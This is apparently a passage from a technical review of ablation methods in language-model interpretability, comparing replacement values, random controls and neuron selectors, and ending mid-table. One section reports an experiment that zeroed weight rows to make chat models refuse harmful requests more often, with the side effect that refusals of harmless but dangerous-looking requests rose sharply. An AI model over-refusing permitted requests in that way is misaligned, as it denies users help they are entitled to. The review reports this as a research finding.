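For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant instead of zero avoids about 89% of the damage. Mean ablation, the usual remedy, still does about three times as much damage as the best constant. Zeroing also changes how components rank by importance. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, so a researcher choosing the most important heads for further study would choose partly different ones depending on the method.

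Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as a benchmark because the altered prompt shares most of its words with the original, so its values fit the rest of the model's state fairly well. It is an imperfect standard, since it leaves some information in place and still does more than eight times as much damage on average as the optimal constant. For the median component, the two methods do similar damage, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference. These may be the components that carry the names, since a value from the altered prompt would point to the wrong person.

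The replacement value can also change where a fact seems to be stored. In a second experiment, on the larger GPT-2-XL, Li and Janson used prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They corrupted the subject's tokens, restored part of the model's normal activity and measured how much of the lost probability of "Paris" came back. Restoring five adjacent attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% when they corrupted the subject with random noise, as earlier researchers had, and at most 42.6% when they used a trained constant. The average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The noise probably left part of the subject readable, because the model still gave the right answer a probability of 12.3%, compared with 8.7% under the constant.

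### A head that mattered only when set to zero

An independent researcher nearly published a finding that depended entirely on using zero as the replacement value. The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a few active "features" out of a large set. One of its roughly 16,000 features became active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. To find which attention head drove this feature, the researcher ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time.

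| Head | Change in the feature under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 appears to drive the feature under zero ablation, but no head appears to drive it under mean ablation. A different feature fell by about 30% when the researcher ablated head 6 with either method, so the choice of method doesn't affect every link between a head and a feature.

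Ablating the 50 features most associated with repetition lowered the model's accuracy at copying repeated text by 10.1 percentage points, while ablating 50 random features as a control lowered it by less than one. This is good evidence that the repetition features matter for copying, but it doesn't show which result for head 3 is right. The researcher cautions that the work covers one model, one layer and one size of autoencoder, that the effect sizes come from a single run, and that it doesn't include resample ablation.

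The researcher thinks the reversal happened because no head's output was exactly zero during training. That is plausible, but the mean-ablation result doesn't rule out that head 3 contributes to the behaviour. The average came from the test prompts, which all contained a repetition. If head 3 signals repetition on every such prompt, its average output includes part of that signal, so mean ablation doesn't fully remove it. Using an average over ordinary text would be a better test.

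### When zero is a normal value

Zero is a more unusual output for some components than for others. The MLP neurons in Meta's OPT models output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so zero is a normal value for them, and zeroing one shows what the model would do if the neuron had not fired. The result can still mislead, because later layers may use an output of zero as evidence that something is absent.

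Other activation functions have different output ranges. GPT-2's neurons can dip slightly below zero, and the gated neurons in models like Llama can take large values of either sign. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction in gated models had negative activations. Zero is within a gated neuron's normal range but isn't necessarily its usual value. Oskin also trained a model with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs are always above zero, so zeroing one gives it a value it cannot produce.

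Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, examined the individual numbers in a head's output before the final weight matrix, which they call attention neurons. Most had values spread symmetrically around zero, but a minority were centred elsewhere, and some had two peaks, neither at zero. If a neuron has two peaks, its mean may fall between them, at a value the neuron rarely takes. They therefore proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's value with its most common one.

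The researchers compared the methods by ablating random sets of attention neurons in four models, including the language models Mistral 7B and RoBERTa Large. The table shows how often the models' top prediction was correct.

| Replacement | Mistral, 50% of neurons | RoBERTa, 50% of neurons | RoBERTa, 90% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 52.6% | 6.4% |
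| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 10.5% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 11.2% |
| Value from a string of random tokens | 26.1% | 24.8% | 7.6% |

Peak ablation did the least damage most often, but in a vision model, peak, mean and zero ablation were statistically indistinguishable. With 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons ablated, zero ablation gave the best accuracy and random tokens gave the lowest prediction loss, although the model barely worked by then. The largest difference in the table is more relevant to interpreting ablations. Replacing half of Mistral's attention neurons lowered accuracy by about 9 points or about 34, depending only on the replacement value.

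Pochinkov and colleagues tested random neurons on varied data, which may explain why the small differences they found between zero and mean ablation seem to conflict with Li and Janson's results. If most of those neurons average close to zero, the two methods insert nearly the same value. A head's average on one narrow task can be much further from zero.

This also makes some later robustness checks less informative than they look. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, and they ablated the top 1%. In five models, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. But the average activations in those models were about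 0.0001 or less, so the two ablations were nearly identical. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, where averages were often well away from zero.

The replacement value also affected their control, which ablated random units. Averaged over the models, ablating the chosen units lowered accuracy by 7.61% with zero and 7.88% with the mean, while ablating random units lowered it by 1.68% with zero and 5.82% with the mean. The difference between chosen and random units therefore shrank from about 5.9 points to 2.1. This may be because the mean, as their appendix describes it, was a single average over all units in all layers, which can be further from an individual unit's usual value than zero is.

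Roll and colleagues found something similar when they damaged weights instead of activations. Replacing the damaged weights with the average of the whole matrix gave almost the same results as replacing them with zero, because that average was very close to zero. Using the average of each row or column made the generated text more variable.

### Findings that survive the change

Li and Subramani ran a stronger check of their own results. They call zero an arbitrary value, and in an appendix they repeated their ablations with averages instead. They calculated a separate average for each component and token position, using altered prompts from the task under test. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for sets of attention heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for sets of neurons, depending on the scoring method.

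The main conclusion became slightly stronger. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy more than ablating another task's, and using the mean as the replacement value widened this gap from 29.4 to 36.1 percentage points under one scoring method and from 26.8 to 30.7 under the other. Some individual results also changed. For neurons chosen by the second scoring method, the necessity score fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its instruction-tuned version.

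*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check on five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Zeroing the heads lowered the score by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. This 4.3-point difference is smaller than the variation in scores between samples of questions, which was about six points.

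These results can agree even though Li and Janson's gaps differ so much, partly because the studies measure different things. Li and Janson measured any change in the predicted probabilities, which most single components changed only slightly, while accuracy changes only when the model's answer does. Ablating a large or important set of components can make the model answer wrongly under either method, even if the two methods produce quite different probabilities.

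### Keeping a circuit and replacing everything else

The replacement value matters even more in tests of sufficiency, which keep a small set of components and ablate the rest. Oskin ran both kinds of test on a model built like GPT-2 small, with a separate circuit for each prediction. The components were single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
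| Replace the circuit: share of predictions that change | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the circuit: share of predictions preserved | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Replacing activations with zero makes the circuit look slightly more necessary and much more sufficient than replacing them with a mean or a value from another prompt. Oskin attributes this to most of what the model adds to the residual stream pushing against the token it eventually predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes this opposition, so the model can predict the right token even if the circuit supports it only weakly. The other replacements keep some of the opposition.

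This complicates Oskin's main result, that a median of eight components at one position can reproduce a prediction, because that test also zeroed everything else at the position. Eight random components didn't reproduce the prediction in any of 115 cases, so zeroing alone can't explain the success. But the experiment doesn't show whether the eight would still be enough if the components that work against the prediction kept their normal values.

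*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a related problem in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. When the researchers zeroed every head outside a comparison group labelled "Near-zero", the model kept about 70% of its accuracy. Yet zeroing only the heads in that group removed just 5.6% of the accuracy. The researchers warn that high accuracy with only one group left intact can come from redundancy, or from the removal of heads that interfere with the answer.

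Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders had already retested three published circuits in 2024, and Li and Subramani cite their paper as evidence that standard circuit metrics can be fragile. One was the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, which its discoverers had reported as accounting for 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues could reproduce that figure by averaging the replacement values over only about four prompts, but the score rose when they used more. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still favours particular wrong names, and that averaging over more prompts mostly cancels out this bias.

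Another of the three circuits identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Its score fell to zero when the other components were given values from another athlete's prompt instead of an average. A model with no information about the athlete would be right a third of the time by guessing. Values from another prompt make it do worse than that by pushing it towards a particular wrong sport.

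The replacement value also affects comparisons between circuit-finding methods. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), some gradient-based methods did well when the test replaced values with ones from another prompt but much worse when it replaced them with zero. Zeroing also raised the lowest expected score from 0 to about 0.5 on some tasks, so the researchers had to rescale the results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that a ranking of GPT-2 small's heads by single ablations scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with the mean.

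Li and Janson found that the replacement value can also change how well a circuit compares with alternatives. They compared the hand-built name-completion circuit with circuits optimised by a search algorithm. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss gap 29% lower than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with gaps 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because researchers had built the original circuit from a detailed understanding of the model. The argument is reasonable but somewhat circular if the test is meant to check that understanding.

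### Is there a correct replacement?

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. On this view, two ablations can give different results without either being wrong. A model completing a sentence about Mary and John has to predict that a name comes next, and then which name. Zeroing the components outside a circuit can remove both kinds of information, so the circuit has to supply both. Replacing those components' outputs with an average over similar prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the right one.

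Miller and colleagues' best evidence comes from tiny transformers compiled from known programs, for which the correct circuit should be clear. Earlier researchers had defined that circuit using zero ablation but tested search algorithms that used values from other prompts. Replacing a value with one from another prompt preserves information that all the prompts share, so the algorithms left out the connections that carry it and seemed to perform poorly. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using values from other prompts and changed two of the algorithms to ablate connections instead of whole components. All three algorithms then found the correct circuit exactly.

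Li and Janson, by contrast, consider zero a poor default for measuring how well the model could do without a component's information. Most of the damage from zeroing the component, they argue, comes from the misleading value this inserts.

But Li and Janson fitted their constants on name-completion prompts alone. The constants can't carry information about which prompt the model was given, but they can still carry the information that a name should come next. Zeroing may do some of its extra damage by removing this shared information, which Miller and colleagues would count as part of the task.

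An average over ordinary text could help separate the two explanations. Suppose two heads both output about 5 on name prompts, but on ordinary text the first averages close to 0 and the second about 5. Zeroing either head may damage the model, and replacing either head's output with its average on name prompts may do little harm. If the behaviour fails when the researcher replaces the first head's output with its ordinary-text average, the model probably needed the signal that a name was due. If the second head causes a failure only when set to zero, the model was relying on a constant present in all text, and the failure is little evidence of how it handles names.

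## Experiments that compare targeted with random ablation

Researchers can test whether a behaviour failed because of the replacement value by changing that value. To test whether the choice of neurons matters, they keep the value fixed and ablate random neurons instead. If this does as much harm as ablating the targeted neurons, the failure is no evidence that the behaviour depends on those neurons in particular.

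A researcher first scores every neuron with a selector, a measure of the neuron's link to the behaviour. They ablate the highest-scoring neurons, for example the top thousand, and measure the behaviour along with several unrelated tasks. Then they do the same with an equal number of random neurons, repeating the draw with several random seeds. Suppose a model scores 80 on both French and arithmetic, and random ablations lower both scores to 75. If the targeted ablation lowers French to 20 and arithmetic to 75, the chosen neurons matter for French in particular. If it lowers both scores to 20, the model needs those neurons for tasks in general.

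One random set of neurons isn't enough for comparison, because it may happen to include an important neuron or miss them all. Even with three random sets, the targeted set would do the most damage one time in four if it were no different from a random one. It takes 19 random sets to reduce that chance to one in twenty, although a very large difference can be convincing with fewer.

### What each control rules out

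Random sets can resemble the targeted set in different ways, and each kind of match rules out a different explanation.

| Control | What it has in common with the targeted set | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Size-matched | Total number of neurons | Losing that many neurons anywhere would cause the failure |
| Layer-matched | Number of neurons from each layer | The targeted neurons are in fragile layers |
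| Module-matched | Number from each type of component, such as attention or MLP | The targeted neurons belong to a fragile type of component |
| Norm-matched | Typical size of the neurons' outputs | The targeted neurons add more than most to the residual stream |

The most common control ablates the same number of neurons, chosen uniformly at random from the whole model. This is a weak test because many neurons do very little, such as those in OPT that never activated on ordinary text. Ablating neurons chosen by a method that tended to pick active ones would therefore damage almost any behaviour more than the random ablation would, even a behaviour the method had never measured.

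Li and Subramani's random sets were module-matched, meaning they had the same mix of component types as the targeted sets. But even a control that matches the targeted set on all four properties may do a different amount of general damage to the model. That difference matters for nearly all behaviours, because they require a working model.

### Two results from older networks

A selector can also seem sensible and still fail to find important neurons. Some units in an image classifier respond strongly to one class of image, which makes them natural candidates for the place where the network recognises that class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit's selectivity as

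$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{other}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{other}}$

where $\mu_{max}$ is its average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{other}$ its average activity for all the others. A unit here was a single neuron in a small network or a whole feature map, a grid of neurons that share weights, in a larger one. The researchers set units to zero, having found that the mean did more damage in these networks. Selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage in a network that reads handwritten digits. In networks that classify small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm.

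*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that later researchers confirmed this result for single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many units together. This would be expected if selective units can compensate for one another's removal, an explanation that *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also suggests. Ablating a trained network also cannot show what the network needed while learning. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important during the first epochs of training.

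In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut analysed a network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Some lesions impaired abstract words more than concrete ones and others did the reverse, a pattern called double dissociation, although the network had no separate module for either. Plaut also compared many random lesions of the same size and found that their effects varied, so results from one or two lesioned networks could mislead. A researcher who ablates one targeted set of neurons and one random set runs the same risk.

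### Language-specific neurons

Multilingual models offer a convenient test, because a researcher can remove a model's supposed French neurons and then check both French and several other languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for such neurons in the MLP blocks of Meta's LLaMA-2 and several other models. For each neuron and each language $k$, they measured $p_k$, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation was above zero. They rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

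$H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$

A neuron's entropy is low if it activates mainly for one or two languages. With three languages, a neuron active on 60%, 5% and 5% of tokens has an entropy of 0.51, while one equally active in all three has an entropy of 1.10. Tang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out any that were rarely active in every language. This gave about 23,000 neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

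They set the neurons for one language at a time to zero, asked the model open-ended questions in six languages, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. The intact model averaged between 2.86 and 4.30, depending on the language. The table shows how many points the model lost after ablation.

| Neurons removed | Loss in the target language | Average loss in the other five | Largest loss in another language |
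|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.48 | 0.63 (French) |
| French | 1.69 | 0.64 | 1.22 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.62 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.02 (Spanish) |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 0.62 | 1.09 (French) |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 0.61 | 1.09 (Chinese) |

Removing random neurons changed the scores by 0.26 points at most, and by almost nothing on average. The number of neurons removed therefore can't explain the losses, but their position might. About 7,000 of the 23,000 selected neurons are in the model's second layer. If the 6,082 French neurons follow the same pattern, roughly 1,850 of them are in that layer, compared with about 76 in a uniform random set of the same size. The selected neurons are also unusually active, since each had to activate on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language, a threshold that only 5% of the measured activation rates exceed.

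The other languages' neurons make a better control than the random ones because Tang and colleagues found them with the same selector and the six sets are similar in size. Chinese lost 1.84 points without its own neurons and between 0.37 and 1.09 without another language's. All six languages lost the most when their own neurons were removed, which is good evidence that the differences between the sets matter. But removing any of the sets also cost the other languages about 0.6 points on average, and in three cases another language lost more points than the target. These neurons therefore seem to have both a language-specific function and a more general one.

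Without its neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered a question about climbing Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. It had lost a way of writing but still understood the question, describing how it stood on the summit and felt excited. The selector may therefore be finding neurons for scripts rather than languages.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested that possibility by rewriting Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters and applying the same selector again. The Jaccard similarity between the new and old sets, which is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set, was typically below 0.3. The new sets' similarity with the English set was close to zero. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the sets much less, with similarities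 often above 0.7 for languages that have distinctive scripts. The name "Hindi neurons" is therefore misleading, because most of these neurons are no longer selected when the same Hindi sentences are written in another alphabet.

Verma and colleagues then zeroed the neurons that the selector had picked for both normal and shuffled text. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of neurons chosen at random from the whole model. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the intact model's, with the control in brackets.

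| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.12 (0.95) | 0.93 (0.99) | 3.05 (0.31) |
| French | 1.12 (1.03) | 0.96 (0.96) | 1.55 (0.95) |
| Hindi | 2.79 (1.06) | 4.35 (1.02) | 1.11 (0.95) |
| Chinese | 1.22 (0.96) | 1.24 (0.99) | 0.84 (0.15) |

The effect on Hindi is large in both Llama models. The rest of the table provides weaker support for the paper's broader conclusion that neurons unaffected by word order are necessary for stable generation. In the larger Llama model, removing the English neurons improved perplexity, and removing the French ones had the same effect as removing random neurons.

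In Gemma, the random controls give erratic results. Ablating one random set cut the perplexity on Chinese by 85%, while ablating another, matched to a different group of neurons, more than tripled it, so a comparison with either tells us little. Most of the differences in the table are statistically significant, some with p-values below $10^{-50}$, but Verma and colleagues calculated these p-values across 100 texts per language. A small p-value therefore means that the difference is consistent across texts, but doesn't tell us whether it would hold for another random set.

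The reported changes also imply an oddly high perplexity for the intact Llama-3.2-1B, about 2,350 on English. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, measured 16.5 for the same model on Wikipedia articles. A model with a perplexity in the thousands predicts so badly that it can improve by accident, which may be why some random ablations seemed to help.

Another of Verma and colleagues' experiments shows that a change in perplexity can be hard to interpret. They replaced the activations of neurons that the selector had picked only for Hindi in its native script, using each neuron's average on English text while the model processed Hindi. Perplexity fell to 0.31 times its original value in the smaller Llama model and rose to 7.74 times in the larger one. They attribute the fall to the model switching to fluent English. That makes sense if perplexity was measured on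 the model's own output, but on a fixed Hindi text, a switch to English should raise perplexity.

If these neurons controlled the output language, setting them to suitable values should make a model answer in the right language. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tried this with four chat models that sometimes answer in the wrong language even when the prompt specifies which to use. They used a different selection method, ranking neurons by how well their activity identifies the language of a text, and chose 2,000 per language. They then fixed each neuron at its median value on text in the desired language.

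The improvement was small and unreliable. Xie and colleagues give the average reduction in wrong-language answers as 0.83%, although the 48 results in their main table average about 2.5 percentage points. Most of that average reduction comes from one model, BLOOMZ, on Japanese, where wrong-language answers fell from 72% to 25% on one task and from 85% to 46% on another. On Indonesian news summaries, the same model's rate rose from 13% to 34%. Answer quality, measured by overlap with reference texts, improved by only 0.1%.

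The intervention usually made words in the desired language more probable, but often not enough to become the model's first choice. It also changed the content of the answers. 19% of Llama-3-8B's answers to Japanese questions became closer in meaning to the reference, and 18% became less close. These results are consistent with Tang and colleagues' ablations, because a model can need certain neurons to produce a language even if adjusting them doesn't reliably control which language it uses, but they count against calling these neurons a language switch.

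### An audit of seven selectors

All these experiments depend on the selector. If it ranks neurons badly, a targeted ablation may miss the relevant ones and remove others that the whole model needs. Eswar and colleagues tested seven selectors by zeroing the components each one ranked lowest and, separately, those it ranked highest. If the ranking is right, removing the lowest-ranked components should do little harm.

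Their "neuron" is a row of weights that produces one output of any matrix in an attention or MLP block. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows, three times as many as it has MLP neurons. Four of the selectors are simple:

- Random assigns arbitrary scores.
- Magnitude uses the average size of a row's weights.
- Wanda multiplies the weights by the typical size of their inputs.
- Mean activation uses the average size of the row's output.

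Another two selectors trace the model's predictions back to individual rows. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up a row's influence on the prediction as the row's output moves from zero to its actual value. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the prediction and works backwards, dividing the credit among the components of each earlier layer. The seventh selector averages the IG and LRP rankings.

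The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after Eswar and colleagues zeroed 30% of its rows. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6 and an average accuracy of 67.1% on eight tasks. The last column gives the correlation between a selector's scores from 8 text samples and its scores from 128.

| Selector | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without the highest-ranked rows | Accuracy without the lowest-ranked rows | Stability of the ranking |
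|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6% | – |
| Magnitude | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 30.8% | – |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5% | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9% | 0.994 |
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 29.2% | 0.913 |
| IG | 98 | 1.40 million | 38.3% | 0.965 |
| IG and LRP combined | 66 | 1.54 million | 39.2% | 0.945 |

In all five models tested, which had between one and twelve billion parameters, the three tracing methods were far better than the others at finding rows that could be removed with less damage. Removing the rows that the combined method ranked lowest gave perplexities between 66 and 187, compared with about 102,000 to 3.2 billion for removing random rows.

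A selector can rank rows nearly the same way across different samples of text and still be wrong about which ones matter, so researchers who trust a selector for its consistency can be misled. Wanda and mean activation had the most stable rankings in the table, but removing the rows they ranked lowest severely damaged the model. In Qwen3-8B, removing Wanda's lowest-ranked rows did about twice as much damage as removing its highest-ranked ones.

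Most of these perplexities come from models that have collapsed, so they need careful interpretation. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that assigned every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A model with a perplexity of 762,286 does worse than that because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. Accuracy shows the collapse more clearly. The LRP and random models both perform at about the level of guessing, even though their perplexities are 830 and 762,286. Even the combined method cut accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 76.6% to 9.2%.

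Smaller ablations are more informative because some of the models still work. With 10% of the rows removed, IG left Llama-3.1-8B with a perplexity of 18 and an accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 40,100 and 31.3% for random rows. The ranking of the selectors can also change with the share of rows removed. In Gemma-3-12B, Wanda and mean activation worked best at 10%, leaving perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, while IG raised it to 57.1. At 30%, Wanda and mean activation did far more damage than IG.

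The number of rows removed from each layer accounts for much of the tracing methods' success. Eswar and colleagues counted how many low-ranked rows were removed from each layer with LRP and IG, then removed the same number from each layer at random.

| Lowest-ranked 30% of rows | Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random rows | 762,286 | 7.19 million |
| Random rows from LRP's layers | 459 | 649 |
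| Rows that LRP chose | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows from IG's layers | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Rows that IG chose | 98 | 229 |

Random rows from the right layers did less damage than the rows LRP chose. LRP's very large lead over uniform random removal therefore comes from avoiding fragile layers, and its choice of rows within each layer contributed nothing. IG chose well within layers, but on a logarithmic scale its choice of layers still accounts for more than 70% of its lead in both models. Eswar and colleagues conclude that the choice of layers alone isn't enough, because the combined method easily beats these controls. Their conclusion holds for the combined method and IG, but not for LRP.

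Part of IG's remaining advantage may come from the structure of the MLP blocks. Each neuron in these models is the product of two numbers that come from rows in two different matrices, so zeroing either row silences it. Removing 30% of the rows at random from each matrix silences 51% of the neurons ($1 - 0.7^2$). A selector that gives a neuron's two rows similar scores could remove the same number of rows but silence as few as 30% of the neurons.

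### Does distribution shift cancel out?

Zeroing so many rows probably puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, and the damage might come from that rather than from the loss of important rows. Eswar and colleagues argue that their design removes this problem. They score each selector by its validity gap, which is the perplexity with the selector's highest-ranked rows zeroed minus the perplexity with its lowest-ranked rows zeroed. They reason that any general effect of zeroing is present in both measurements, so subtracting cancels it.

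The arithmetic doesn't quite work, because perplexity is an exponential. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average prediction losses without the lowest- and highest-ranked rows, and let a common shock add $c$ to both. The gap becomes

$e^{b+c} - e^{a+c} = e^c\left(e^b - e^a\right)$

A shock that adds the same amount $c$ to both losses multiplies both perplexities by the same factor, and so multiplies the gap between them. If the two perplexities would otherwise be 20 and 50, a shock that multiplies both by ten raises the gap from 30 to 300. Subtracting the losses instead cancels the shock, since $(b + c) - (a + c) = b - a$, where $a$ and $b$ are the losses without it.

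Subtraction cannot remove a shock that differs between the two sets of rows. Suppose one row carries no information about the input, like the head in the earlier example that always output about 5, but zeroing it does great damage. Another row varies around zero and carries a little useful information, so zeroing it does slight damage. A selector that ranks the first row high and the second low will have a large validity gap, mostly because of the misleading zero. IG is especially likely to rank them this way because it measures each row's influence starting from an output of zero.

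Eswar and colleagues also point to the random selector, whose gap they describe as near zero or negative. Its gaps range from about −3 billion in Gemma to 48,000 in Llama-3.2-3B, so they are small only compared with even larger numbers. More importantly, both of its measurements use random rows, so any gap between them is noise and can't show whether the other selectors favour rows for which zero is a harmful value. Repeating the audit with each row's output fixed at its average would test this directly. If the other selectors' gaps mostly disappeared, those selectors would have been finding rows that are harmful to zero rather than rows whose information the model depends on.

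### Making a model refuse by removing rows

Most ablations make a behaviour disappear, but breaking the model can have the same effect. Eswar and colleagues' second experiment avoids much of this ambiguity by making a behaviour appear. They zeroed rows in four chat models to make them refuse harmful requests more often.

One study first measured how strongly a model preferred openings such as "I must decline" to ones such as "Sure". It used LRP or IG to trace this preference to individual rows, and looked for rows that encouraged compliance more on harmful prompts than on similar harmless ones. A penalty kept out rows that were important for ordinary text. For each of five kinds of harmful request, the researchers then drew three layer-matched random sets to compare with the LRP rows in Llama-3.1-8B. The intact model answers 51% of the GSM8K maths problems correctly.

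| Type of request | Rows zeroed | Refusals, LRP rows | Refusals, random rows | Perplexity, LRP rows | Maths accuracy lost, LRP rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 13 | 22 points |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 13 | 32 points |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 13 | 28 points |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 40 | 51 points |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 50 | 51 points |

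Removing random rows didn't increase refusal, so choosing the right layers isn't enough. Eswar and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the particular rows. Three random sets are probably enough because the differences are large, but the control left out the penalty that protected ordinary language. The random rows, unlike the chosen ones, can therefore include parts that the model needs for writing. When the researchers zeroed a random 2% of rows in a separate test, perplexity rose to 32 and the model solved no maths problems. With a random 10% removed, it may have been unable to write a coherent refusal. Removing random rows also lowered refusal of hateful requests from the intact model's 48.8%, as general damage would.

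The most striking comparison in the table, 76.8% against 0.3% for medical requests, is therefore one of the least informative. By then, the LRP ablation had also damaged the model so badly that it could not solve any of the maths problems.

The mean-activation selector provides a fairer control. For hateful requests, one ablation removed the 0.5% of rows chosen by this selector, and another removed the 0.5% chosen by IG. Both left perplexity at 13 and lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by about six points. But removing the IG rows raised refusal to 84.4%, while removing the mean-activation rows lowered it to 12.4%. Because the two ablations did similar general damage, that damage can't explain the increase in refusal.

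The ablation seems to have lowered the models' threshold for refusing rather than improved their recognition of harm. The edited models rarely refused the harmless prompts that Eswar and colleagues had paired with the harmful ones, but on a harder test of harmless requests that look dangerous, refusals rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88% for the tracing methods. Perplexity rose by only two to four points on hate and crime, despite the large losses in maths, so a researcher who checked perplexity alone would have missed most of the damage.

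LRP and IG achieved these effects with largely different rows. Among the top 1% of rows for each kind of request, their Jaccard similarity was between 3% and 6% in all four models, so they shared about 6 to 11% of each set, compared with 1% for two random sets. Eswar and colleagues infer that refusal is redundant and that each set is one of many that would work, so they do not claim that the rows are necessary for compliance. Another possibility is that the few shared rows produce much of the effect, which a researcher could test by ablating them alone and then ablating each set without them.

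The paper also describes refusal as concentrated in the MLP blocks, because 77.6% of LRP's top rows in Llama-3.1-8B come from the two matrices that feed the MLP neurons. But those matrices contain two-thirds of all the rows in the model, so about 67% of a random set would come from them too. The top rows are therefore only slightly concentrated there, and a module-matched control would show whether that matters.

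The selector also affects how many neurons a behaviour appears to need. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the rest at their averages, then did the reverse. When they chose neurons with a relative of LRP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and fixing those neurons at their averages removed nearly all of it. With IG, they needed more neurons for the same result. The choice of unit mattered even more, because when they used IG to score the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of the neurons inside it, they needed about a hundred times as many units. Since the count varied for the same model and behaviour, "about 200 neurons" describes the best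 set found so far, and a better selector might find a smaller one.

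## Searches for the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks the model

Searches for the neurons behind one behaviour can return different sets, depending on how the neurons are selected. Some researchers have instead looked for the smallest set whose removal destroys every behaviour at once. In many models, three to ten neurons are enough. A set chosen for one ability may happen to include these neurons, so removing it can break the whole model and mislead anyone trying to locate that ability.

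Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They first gave each model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia 100 times, adding strong random noise to the token vectors each time. A neuron's score is the average difference between its activations on the clean and noisy versions:

$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|A_s^{clean} - A_{i,s}^{noisy}\right|$

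They then zeroed the highest-scoring neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold:

$\Delta = \log_{10}\frac{PPL_{masked}}{PPL_{intact}} \geq 1$

The table gives results for five of the models on a larger sample of Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
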